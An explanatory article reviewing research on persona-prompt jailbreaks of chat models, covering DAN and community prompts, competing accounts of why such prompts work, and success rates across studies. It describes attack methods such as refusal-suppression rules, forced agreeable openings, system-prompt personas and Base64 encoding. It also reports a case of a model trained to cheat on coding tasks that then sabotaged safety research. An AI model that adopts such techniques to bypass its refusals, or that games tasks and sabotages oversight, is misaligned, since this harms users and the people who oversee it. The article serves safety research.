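# Persona prompts as jailbreaks: does imitating a compliant writer make a language model comply?

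## How models learn to refuse, and what a persona prompt asks of them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train the models behind chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, including those for help with building a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. The persona prompt is one of the earliest and simplest jailbreaks. It tells the model to answer as somebody else, such as a villain, a novelist or a cheerful know-it-all who answers every question.

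A persona prompt changes neither the model nor the request, so it is a little odd that adding one ever makes the model comply. The obvious explanation is that the model imitates the character, and the character wouldn't refuse. Whether that is right depends on where refusals come from and on what a persona prompt contains besides the persona.

### From text predictor to Assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads produces a base model, which generates text by picking a likely token, adding it to the end, and predicting again.

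Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. Continuing that story well requires some understanding of what David wants, just as continuing a forum argument requires some understanding of each person arguing. So a base model learns many characters and kinds of writer, along with their voices and habits. The field calls these characters and kinds of writer personas.

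A base model has no settled character. If it is given a transcript in which an "Assistant" answers a user's questions helpfully, it will keep answering helpfully, because that is the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues mention an early setup that did this by putting fourteen sample conversations at the top of the prompt. Developers now also change the model itself, in a stage called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: curated conversations for the model to copy, rewards from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings, and training against a written specification. The format is still a dialogue, and the training still works on what the Assistant says in it, so the Assistant is also a character, the one the model plays by default.

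Models learn to refuse through the same process. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to refuse. A model reads a risky request together with the company's written policy, reasons about whether to comply, and answers. A judge model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. In a second stage, training rewards it for refusing when it should.

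This teaches a model more about what a bad request looks like than about what a dangerous answer contains. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Neither used a persona, so a change of wording can be enough to avoid a refusal, and it may also explain why some persona prompts work as jailbreaks.

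For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward for each answer to *h* × *s*, where *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward and a curt refusal gets little, but a reply that gives general information without the dangerous specifics can score well. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes the same shift in post-training research more widely. As a result of this shift, checking whether a model refused is less informative for new models than for old ones.

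### The request and its wrapper

Suppose a film club runs a chat model and has told it not to give away the ending of a new murder mystery. A member asks who the killer is, and the model declines, perhaps offering a review instead. The member then asks it to write as a gossipy usher who has seen the film forty times, talking in the foyer after the late show and recounting every twist in order. The member is still asking for the same information. If the model now reveals the ending, the request has worked as a simple jailbreak. The example differs from most real refusals in that an instruction forbids the spoiler, whereas real refusals come mostly from training.

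The wrapper is everything the member added. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides such wrappers into three parts: a persona, here the usher; a scenario, here the foyer after the late show; and a closing set of task, rules and output instructions, here the demand for every twist in order. People tend to call the whole wrapper a persona prompt, which causes a good deal of confusion. If the wrapper works, the reason may be the usher, or it may be the demand for every twist alone.

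In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "persona prompt" more narrowly, to mean a character description that isn't tied to any particular request. It usually sits in the system prompt (the text an operator places ahead of the conversation). By that definition, the standard line telling a model that it is a helpful assistant is also a persona prompt. Their experiments started from 35 characters from novels and films, with the names and backstories removed to leave mostly traits.

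### How users got there first

The technique came from hobbyists. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a college student posted on Reddit about a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", an AI that supposedly had no rules to follow. According to the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the student got the idea from a forum where people were making ChatGPT impersonate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage mean girl. Within days, some users found that DAN had begun to refuse requests too. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, and they rewrote the prompt until it worked again, numbering the versions. The fifth, in February 2023, added a points game that penalised the model for dropping the character, which made it hard to tell how much of the prompt's effect came from the character itself.

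The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners, who used it for getting around Apple's restrictions on apps, according to *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023). Metz profiles a student who ran a website where visitors posted jailbreak prompts and voted on how well they worked. One prompt told the model to play an evil confidant. It could get lock-picking advice out of the original ChatGPT, but seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4.

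Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from that same site by technique. About 97% relied on pretence, which includes playing a character and presenting the request as a research experiment. Many prompts fell into more than one category. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, assembled the largest collection, with 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, gathered from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, nearly four in five did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. From September 2023, most new prompts appeared on the prompt-sharing websites instead of on Reddit and Discord.

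Shen and colleagues also found that the average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens long, about 50% longer than an ordinary prompt, and that most were close in meaning to harmless requests for role-playing games, which makes them hard to filter. These prompts are also poor evidence about what causes a model to comply. People kept whatever seemed to work and added more, so any of half a dozen ingredients may explain why a community prompt succeeds.

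### Villains, professionals and agreeable writers

The characters in these prompts have different reasons for answering. An openly villainous character, such as the evil confidant, answers because harm doesn't bother him or because he enjoys it. DAN is similar, but is better described as a character who ignores rules than as one who wishes anybody ill. Its inventor told the Washington Post that the aim was never to make ChatGPT evil.

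A professional persona has a job that gives it a reason to answer. For example, a chemist teaches, and a screenwriter needs a scene to be believable. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under US law, tests both DAN and a screenwriter persona, and its screenwriter prompt also includes instructions not to refuse.

Another persona is the agreeable writer, who never declines a request and always goes into detail, with neither malice nor an excuse. The gossipy usher is roughly this sort.

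Most studies test villains and professionals, but an agreeable writer is a cleaner test of imitation because the persona adds only a willingness to answer. A villain also adds hostility, and a professional adds a purpose that might make the answer seem legitimate. However, describing a writer who never declines is very close to ordering the model not to decline, so if the prompt works, the model may just be following an order.

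Two papers from 2026 come close to testing this persona, and their results don't obviously agree. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) produced a compliant persona by altering the internal numbers of two models, and refusals nearly vanished in one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports examples in which the same model, given a cooperative persona by an ordinary prompt, still refused politely and firmly. When the researchers altered the model's internal numbers instead, the change seemed to override its safety training.

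These few sample responses are weak evidence, but they suggest that being agreeable, in the everyday sense, doesn't mean never declining. A cooperative person can still say no, and will probably say it nicely. A prompt that only makes the persona agreeable may therefore not change how often the model refuses.

### Activations, directions and steering

A model processes each token through a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called activations, and in this model the list has 4,096 numbers. Together they define a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Altering the activations moves the point in some direction, and some directions correspond to things people have words for.

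Zhong and Li found a refusal direction using a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They ran 450 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones through each model, averaged the last-token activations over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then rescaled the result to length 1 to get the direction *r*. For the compliant persona, they did the same kind of subtraction between prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite.

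Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *v* is the direction, steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A researcher can also remove a direction *r* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*, which deletes only the part of the activations that points along *r*. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more and removing it makes the model refuse less, the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

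Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis in a similar way. They averaged a model's activations when it answered as itself, then subtracted the average of its activations across many roles, from consultant to ghost. A model's position along this axis roughly measures how far it has moved from its default character.

Steering is useful for studying imitation because it changes the model's activations while the prompt stays fixed, so the model receives no new instruction to obey. But steering too strongly can break the model. Users of commercial chatbots also can't access the activations, so steering results show how a shift in persona can affect refusals, but not whether a paragraph of text produces the same shift.

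### What counts as success

A model playing the usher might also write three paragraphs about the popcorn and never name the killer. It hasn't refused, but it hasn't revealed the secret either. Much of the disagreement about jailbreaks is about how to score a reply like this.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The popcorn reply lowers this rate, but it is not harmful compliance, which means an answer that gives concrete help towards a harmful aim. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study's judge counts as successful, so whether the popcorn reply raises it depends on the judge. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by sorting answers into refusals, harmful compliance and "other". Zhong and Li have a similar third category for output that is incoherent or only partly leaks something harmful.

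Early studies often counted any response that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be. They tested eight attacks on three models using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A check for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, but a judge that also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. Persona prompts can produce a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues got GPT-4o-mini to almost stop refusing, but its harmful answers hardly increased.

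The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate, because many studies count a request as a success if any attempt gets through. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved.

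Some of the requests in these tests aren't really harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects to a study that found its highest success rate on political campaigning, a topic that OpenAI's policy restricted but models often helped with anyway. ChatGPT wrote a set of campaign emails when Shen and colleagues asked for them plainly, but declined under one of the jailbreak personas on the grounds that the character existed for something else.

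## Two explanations of why a persona prompt could work

If a persona prompt gets a model to give harmful help that it would otherwise have refused, there are two possible explanations. The imitation account is that the model predicts what a compliant writer would say, and so produces it. The instruction-conflict account is that the prompt contains orders, and the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. The two accounts could both be true of the same prompt, but researchers can test them against each other because they differ on which parts of the prompt matter.

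### A mixture of writers

A model that continues a text has no direct information about who is writing it. It has only the text so far, which usually fits several kinds of writer. One can therefore write its probability for any answer as a weighted average over possible writers:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(writer | prompt) × *p*(answer | writer, prompt)

The sum is over all the writers. The first factor is a writer's weight, which is the probability, given the prompt, that this writer produces what comes next. The second is the probability of the answer if that writer produces it. On the imitation account, a persona prompt works by raising the weight of writers who comply, without having to make any of them more willing.

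The film club example can be simplified to two possible writers, with invented numbers. The gossipy usher has a weight of 0.02 and reveals the killer 95% of the time. The refusing Assistant has the remaining 0.98 and reveals the killer 1% of the time. The chance of a spoiler is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.9%.

Suppose the added persona text is 100 times as likely to come before a reply from the usher as before a reply from the refusing Assistant. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds on the usher by that factor, so they rise from 1:49 to 100:49. The usher's weight is now 100/149, or about 0.67, and the Assistant's has fallen to about 0.33. The chance of a spoiler becomes 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.01, or about 64%, even though the Assistant's own chance of giving one is still 1%.

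The result depends heavily on the starting weight. If the usher had started at one in a million, the same evidence would have raised the chance of a spoiler by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. So a prompt could succeed on one model and have no effect on another, even if both portray the usher identically. Developers can also work on the second factor by training a model to keep refusing while it plays a character.

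The formula isn't a discovery about language models, though. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that one can split any probability distribution over text into components like this, for example by the source of the training data. The split only becomes informative if the components differ enough for a prompt to favour one of them. Wolf and colleagues assume that they do, and prove that some prompt can then bring out a badly behaved component however small its weight, provided the weight isn't zero. The number of sentences needed is at most

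(log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

where *w* is the component's starting weight, β measures how much each sentence distinguishes it from the well-behaved component, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may still fall short of the component's. Because of the logarithm, making a bad writer a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences. For one behaviour in Llama 2 13B chat, the researchers put β at roughly 20, which makes that about a third of a sentence.

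The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that a paragraph describing a villain is one. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model retrained to behave badly as a stand-in. The chat model's behaviour did shift after roughly three sentences of the copy's text, about as many as the theory suggested. But the behaviour tested was a lack of agreeableness, which is quite different from giving dangerous instructions.

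### Once an answer has begun

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so the opening words of an answer, like the prompt, are evidence about who is writing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the usher opens with something agreeable 95% of the time and the refusing Assistant does so 1% of the time. An agreeable opening multiplies the odds of the usher over the Assistant by 95. The usher's weight rises from 2% to about 66% without a persona prompt, and reaches 99.5% with one. The calculation is the same whether the model chose the opening words or the user supplied them, as some interfaces allow.

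Earlier text can also be evidence for the Assistant persona, as when the model has already refused once. Wolf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a user who tries to shift a model over several turns needs more text in total than one who uses a single prompt, because the model's own well-behaved replies repeatedly shift it back.

Real models are sensitive to how an answer starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) links several kinds of attack to refusal training that mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method that also affects later tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, this method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Models trained with it were also better at refusing to continue an answer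 that an attacker had begun.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the Assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at that marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so better the further the answer had gone. Activations at the answer's ordinary words separated them much less clearly.

This could mean that the model gives the Assistant less weight during a harmful answer and more again at the marker. A simpler explanation is that training may have attached refusal to the marker and the few tokens after it. Getting past those tokens would then be enough to avoid a refusal, with no change of writer. The imitation account predicts that the opening matters, but this is weak evidence for it because the simpler explanation predicts the same thing.

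### Do models keep track of who is writing?

The imitation account can be right only if models infer something about a writer from text and use it to choose what comes next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with a made-up encyclopedia, where the right answer was known. The encyclopedia had three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by one author, whose type was not labeled.

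A small neural network trained on these articles learned to distinguish the author types anyway. A simple classifier identified the author type of a new article 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. This small example shows both halves of the formula, because the network inferred the author type and that affected the text it produced.

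Andreas also gives an example from GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. In the prompt, a character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was wrong. A few words about the character changed the character's answer, even though the model could still give the correct physics. A persona jailbreak would similarly need the character to be willing to say things that the Assistant would not.

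A few months earlier, the pseudonymous writer janus had made a broader argument in the essay *Simulators*, which distinguishes the trained model (the simulator) from the characters and situations that appear in its text (the simulacra). The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does during an exam but aren't what the exam tests. Similarly, a refusal or a harmful answer from one character is little evidence of what the model would write for another.

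The essay also warns against imagining a fixed set of people copied from the training data. Most prompts never appeared there, and a model can combine familiar pieces into characters nobody wrote. It could therefore imitate an usher who gives away endings, or a writer who has never declined anything, even if the training data contains neither. The list of writers in the formula is a simplification, and probably quite a crude one.

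*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model can answer every question consistently without having picked one. If the player regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

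They also argue that a jailbreak shows only that the model can portray nasty characters as well as nice ones, not that it has exposed the model's true nature. However, they set out to describe base models. It is harder to say whether a model still behaves like a mixture of characters after a company has trained it to be one of them, and that is the question that matters for refusals.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this numerically on models that had been through post-training. They filled a prompt with up to 128 sample exchanges in which the Assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a certain personality would, such as a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They also steered the model's activations towards the personality.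 Their formula adds the two influences together:

log odds of the personality = *b* + *gN*^*k* + *am*

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *N* is the number of examples, and *m* is the steering strength. The researchers fit *a*, *b*, *g* and *k* to the data. Each new example adds a little less than the one before. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

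As examples add evidence to the log odds, the first few hardly change the model's answers, the next few change them sharply, and further examples make little difference. Similarly, in the film club, 100-to-1 evidence raised the chance of a spoiler from 3% to 64%, but more evidence of the same strength would raise it only to about 95%.

This is the best quantitative support for the mixture idea, but it supports a narrower claim than the imitation account of jailbreaks. The prompts contained example answers instead of a character description. Each answer was a single word, and agreeing with a narcissist's opinions is much easier than writing something dangerous. The models were also small, and the main results came from one with 8 billion parameters.

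### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extended this idea to post-training with their persona selection model. They start from the claim that the personas a base model has learned include many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Each training conversation is then evidence about which version is speaking. Versions that would have given the Assistant's reply gain weight, and the rest lose weight.

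Even after this training, a range of Assistants remains possible, so the text of a conversation can keep changing how likely each one is. Marks and colleagues use this to explain jailbreaks that fill a prompt with sample exchanges in which the Assistant answers harmful questions. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant answers everything.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training that had surprisingly wide effects. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had inferred what kind of person cheats. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the wider effects disappeared, because cheating on request is little evidence of anyone's character. They compare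 this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

A model can adopt a persona's voice and still keep the Assistant's refusals, which is a problem for the imitation account. When a user asks a model to play a villain, the model may treat the villainy as a performance by the Assistant, because the user requested it. In the school play example, the Assistant could imitate the gossipy usher's voice and still withhold the killer's name. Imitation explains a jailbreak only if the persona also displaces the Assistant's refusals.

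*R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on getting models to use personas well, makes a related distinction between selecting a persona and realising it. Its formula is the mixture formula with an integral in place of the sum. The formula describes the model's overall behaviour and doesn't assume that selection and realisation happen in separate parts of the network. A jailbreak could fail at selection, if the model never gives the compliant writer much weight, or at realisation, if the imitation is unconvincing and contains nothing useful.

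Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain an important part of what a chat model does, but they don't claim that personas explain everything. They also don't claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character, or that a model always stays in character or portrays the character well. Their persona selection model allows post-training to teach new abilities, and they are unsure whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no persona. They are also unsure whether the theory will hold for future models, since companies sharply increased the amount of post-training in 2025 and Anthropic expected that to continue. This is a reason for caution about applying results from older models to newer ones.

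### Instructions that compete with refusal

The instruction-conflict account comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Companies train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually don't conflict, but in this account a jailbreak makes them conflict by arranging the prompt so that the model can't refuse without breaking an instruction or writing something very improbable. *Jailbroken* calls this "competing objectives".

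The researchers tested 30 prompt designs on 32 harmful requests. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was accurate or useful. One design mentioned no character but gave the model style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. With this design, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage refusal wording, the rate fell to zero.

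A second design used a prompt telling the model to begin with an agreeable opening, and it succeeded on 22% of requests. The rate was 6% when a neutral greeting replaced that opening, and 3% when the requests were sent on their own. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, then answers the request because a refusal would be an improbable continuation of the agreeable opening.

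The second step closely resembles the imitation account, so Wei and colleagues' theory includes some imitation. Here, "the instruction-conflict account" means only the part of their theory about following instructions. Both accounts predict that demanding an agreeable opening will help, so a prompt that does this can't distinguish between them.

On this view, DAN is mostly a set of instructions. It contains many detailed orders about how to play the part, and an instruction to start replies with the character's name. The character is mainly a reason for following the orders, and another reason might work just as well.

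The evil confidant prompt failed on all 32 requests to GPT-4 when Wei and colleagues put it in the user's message, but succeeded on 53% when they used it as the system prompt. The description of the character was the same, but post-training teaches models to give the system prompt more authority, so this seems to support the instruction-conflict account. The result isn't decisive, because the system prompt is also where an operator normally says who the model is, and a description there may be stronger evidence about the writer.

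Wei and colleagues' second idea, "mismatched generalization", is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of a model's training. A model may learn to understand an unusual format from its training text without ever seeing a refusal in that format. Their clearest example was Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand encoded requests, but GPT-4's greater ability to read them made it vulnerable, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones.

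*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to combinations of attacks. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is unlike anything in the model's safety training.

A persona prompt might also work because it differs from the requests used in refusal training. If most of those requests were short and plain, a request surrounded by several hundred words of role-playing game would be unfamiliar. The persona would be incidental, and a long prompt about anything sufficiently strange might have the same effect. This is a third explanation, although Wei and colleagues present it alongside the conflict between objectives.

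In their tests, the most successful role-play prompt from the jailbreak website got answers to 97% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4, but none from Claude v1.3, whose training did cover role play. Claude refused even a harmless test question when it came inside the role-play prompts. A model judging what each character would do should have answered that question, so it seems more likely that Claude had learned to refuse anything that looked like those prompts. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other method still worked on Claude.

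### Four predictions that separate the accounts

Because most successful jailbreak prompts mix a character with orders and an unusual format, researchers need cases in which the explanations predict different results.

If persona prompts work through imitation, a description of a willing character should increase harmful compliance even without rules against refusing or demands about format, because it changes who is likely to be writing. If they work through instruction conflict, the description should have little effect, and the rules should have most of their effect without it. This test can't fully separate the two explanations, since telling a model to answer as somebody is already an instruction. It separates them better if the description covers the character's life and habits and never mentions answering or refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues divide a wrapper into persona, scenario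 and output instructions, which lets a researcher add or remove each part while keeping the request the same.

If the model is imitating the persona, the persona's traits should also matter. With length and instructions held constant, the model should comply more often when such a person would be more likely to give the answer. A reckless character should raise compliance, and a scrupulous one should lower it below the rate for the bare request. The effect of traits should also depend on the topic. The jailbreak prompts that Lu and colleagues used cover 44 kinds of harm and match each with characters who would plausibly go along with it, such as an embittered tutor for academic cheating. A model imitating that tutor should help more with cheating than with revenge porn. On the instruction-conflict account, the choice of character shouldn't matter much if the instructions are the same. If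 unfamiliarity is the cause, a strange but scrupulous character should work about as well as a strange and reckless one.

Another test is to leave a successful persona prompt unchanged but reverse the shift in persona it caused inside the model, for instance by steering the model back along the Assistant Axis. The imitation account predicts that refusals will return, while the instruction-conflict account predicts that they mostly won't, because the instructions are still in the prompt. However, if the steering direction overlaps with the refusal direction, steering will increase refusals regardless of what caused the jailbreak. A convincing experiment would therefore remove that overlap first and check that the model still answers harmless requests.

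The last prediction concerns attacks that contain no persona. Instruction conflict and poor coverage in training both predict that plain orders and odd formats can succeed with nobody to imitate. The imitation explanation has a strong and a modest version. In the strong version, every jailbreak works by changing the writer the model imitates, so attacks without a persona should either fail or turn out to shift the persona inside the model anyway. Optimised strings of nonsense are an awkward case for this version, although Marks and colleagues reply that such strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant without replacing it. The modest version says only that imitation explains why persona prompts work, so the success of other attacks doesn't refute it. But their success does mean that a model can comply for reasons unrelated to personas, and those reasons may also contribute to the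 success of persona prompts.

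## How often persona prompts succeed, and how useful the answers are

Persona prompts worked well in 2023, at least by the standards researchers used then. Models have since become harder to jailbreak, and researchers have become stricter about what counts as success. The stricter standards matter for explaining persona prompts, because a prompt that only stops a model from refusing needs less explanation than one that also gets useful answers.

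### The 2023 results

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, started from 43 kinds of harm that AI companies' policies prohibited, such as promoting disinformation campaigns. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a question, five characters who would plausibly answer it, and three prompts per character. The researchers sampled three answers to every prompt, for a total of 1,935 answers per model. For comparison, they asked each question 20 times without a persona.

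GPT-4 was also the judge. It read each answer and decided whether it contained harmful content of the intended kind. By that measure, the persona prompts raised GPT-4's own rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48%. The same prompts raised Claude 2's rate from 1.40% to 61.03%, and that of Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model, from 0.23% to 35.92%. (One passage in the paper swaps the last two results, but the abstract and the table of results agree on this version.)

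These are shares of individual answers, so repeated attempts don't inflate them. The paper's claim of a 185-fold increase for GPT-4 is less reliable, because the starting rate of 0.23% is two harmful answers out of 860. One more harmful answer would have cut the increase to about 122-fold.

The questions are a bigger problem. Shah and colleagues describe them as instructions that a model would decline by default, but the examples they print are mostly harmless. One asks how someone might spread their perspective widely, and another asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model will usually answer these without a persona. It gives a harmful answer when it plays a propagandist because a propagandist has harmful things to say. For questions like these, the persona prompt changes what the user is asking for rather than overcoming a refusal.

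The results are therefore better evidence that models imitate characters than that imitation overcomes refusals. Averaged over the three models, the prompts were most successful at getting them to promote xenophobia (96%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%), all of which a character can do just by saying what he thinks. Shah and colleagues also got detailed instructions for making drugs and explosives, but for those examples a person edited the generated prompts and kept the conversation going, which took 10 to 30 minutes per attack. Researchers were still using the automated prompts in 2026 to study what personas change inside a model.

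### Fewer refusals, but not much more harm

Zhang and colleagues tested their prompts on requests that models actually refuse. A program repeatedly combined and reworded their 35 character descriptions and kept the versions that produced the fewest refusals. The researchers used 200 requests to develop the prompts and 1,720 others to test them. Of the test requests, 520 came from AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests, and 1,200 came from the TrustLLM benchmark, whose requests already contain jailbreak attempts.

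The researchers used a classifier to count refusals, and GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was harmful and rate its harm from 1 (none) to 5. The table gives the results without and with a persona when they tested each prompt on the model they had developed it for.

| Model | Requests | Refused | Judged harmful | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AdvBench | 98.7% → 1.3% | 4.8% → 5.0% | 1.10 → 1.22 |
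| GPT-4o-mini | TrustLLM | 84.8% → 3.4% | 22.5% → 28.8% | 1.57 → 1.85 |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 99.2% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 4.4% | 1.10 → 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | TrustLLM | 90.9% → 2.2% | 25.7% → 33.5% | 1.38 → 2.04 |

Refusals almost disappeared, but harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point on the plain requests and by six to eight points on those that already contained a jailbreak. Instead of refusing, the models mostly changed the subject.

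The paper's abstract gives a different figure, a 50–70% cut in refusals, which leaves out both the best and the worst results. This range seems to come from tests of a prompt on models other than the one it was developed on. On TrustLLM, the prompt developed on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals by 72 points in GPT-4o and by about 50 points in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut refusals by only 12 points on AdvBench and 19 on TrustLLM.

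Zhang and colleagues also combined the personas with other attacks, such as rephrasing a request persuasively or writing it in transliterated Arabic. According to the abstract, adding a persona raised the success rate by 10–20%. In the main results, the change ranged from −2.4 to +27.4 points across 16 combinations, with an average gain of 14.7. The average falls within the abstract's range, but fewer than half of the combinations do.

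Some of these gains in success rate came with little or no increase in how harmful the answers were on average. Adding a persona to one of the transliteration attacks on GPT-4o-mini raised the share of AdvBench answers judged harmful from 42.5% to 68.1%, but the average harm rating rose only from 2.16 to 2.21. When a persona was added to persuasive rephrasing on GPT-4o, the share rose from 54.6% to 71.2%, while the average rating fell from 3.30 to 3.14. The same judge produced both measures. Perhaps many of the extra successes were mildly harmful answers that barely met the threshold for being judged harmful.

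Zhang and colleagues suggest that a persona weakens refusal and so makes the model easier to exploit with another attack. That's plausible, and it would explain why the persona does so little alone. But their program selected prompts only for avoiding refusals, so it did not favor characters who give harmful answers over characters who change the subject. A search that rewarded harmful answers might have found more dangerous personas.

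### Current frontier models

The most capable models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak, although this varies a lot between companies. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, ran a comparison in June and July using 1,500 attacks assembled from 67 components (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). One component sets up a persona in the system prompt, and others include role-play stories, false claims of authority and encoded text. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

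Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that an experienced tester put together, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these attacks contained personas, but the public report identifies components by number, not name, when it compares their effects, so readers can't tell how much the personas contributed.

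The closest figure to a success rate for persona prompts comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a paper from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tried four families of attack with 7,826 harmful requests. One family consisted of six fixed templates, including a role-play template in the style of DAN. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. Together, the six templates succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%).

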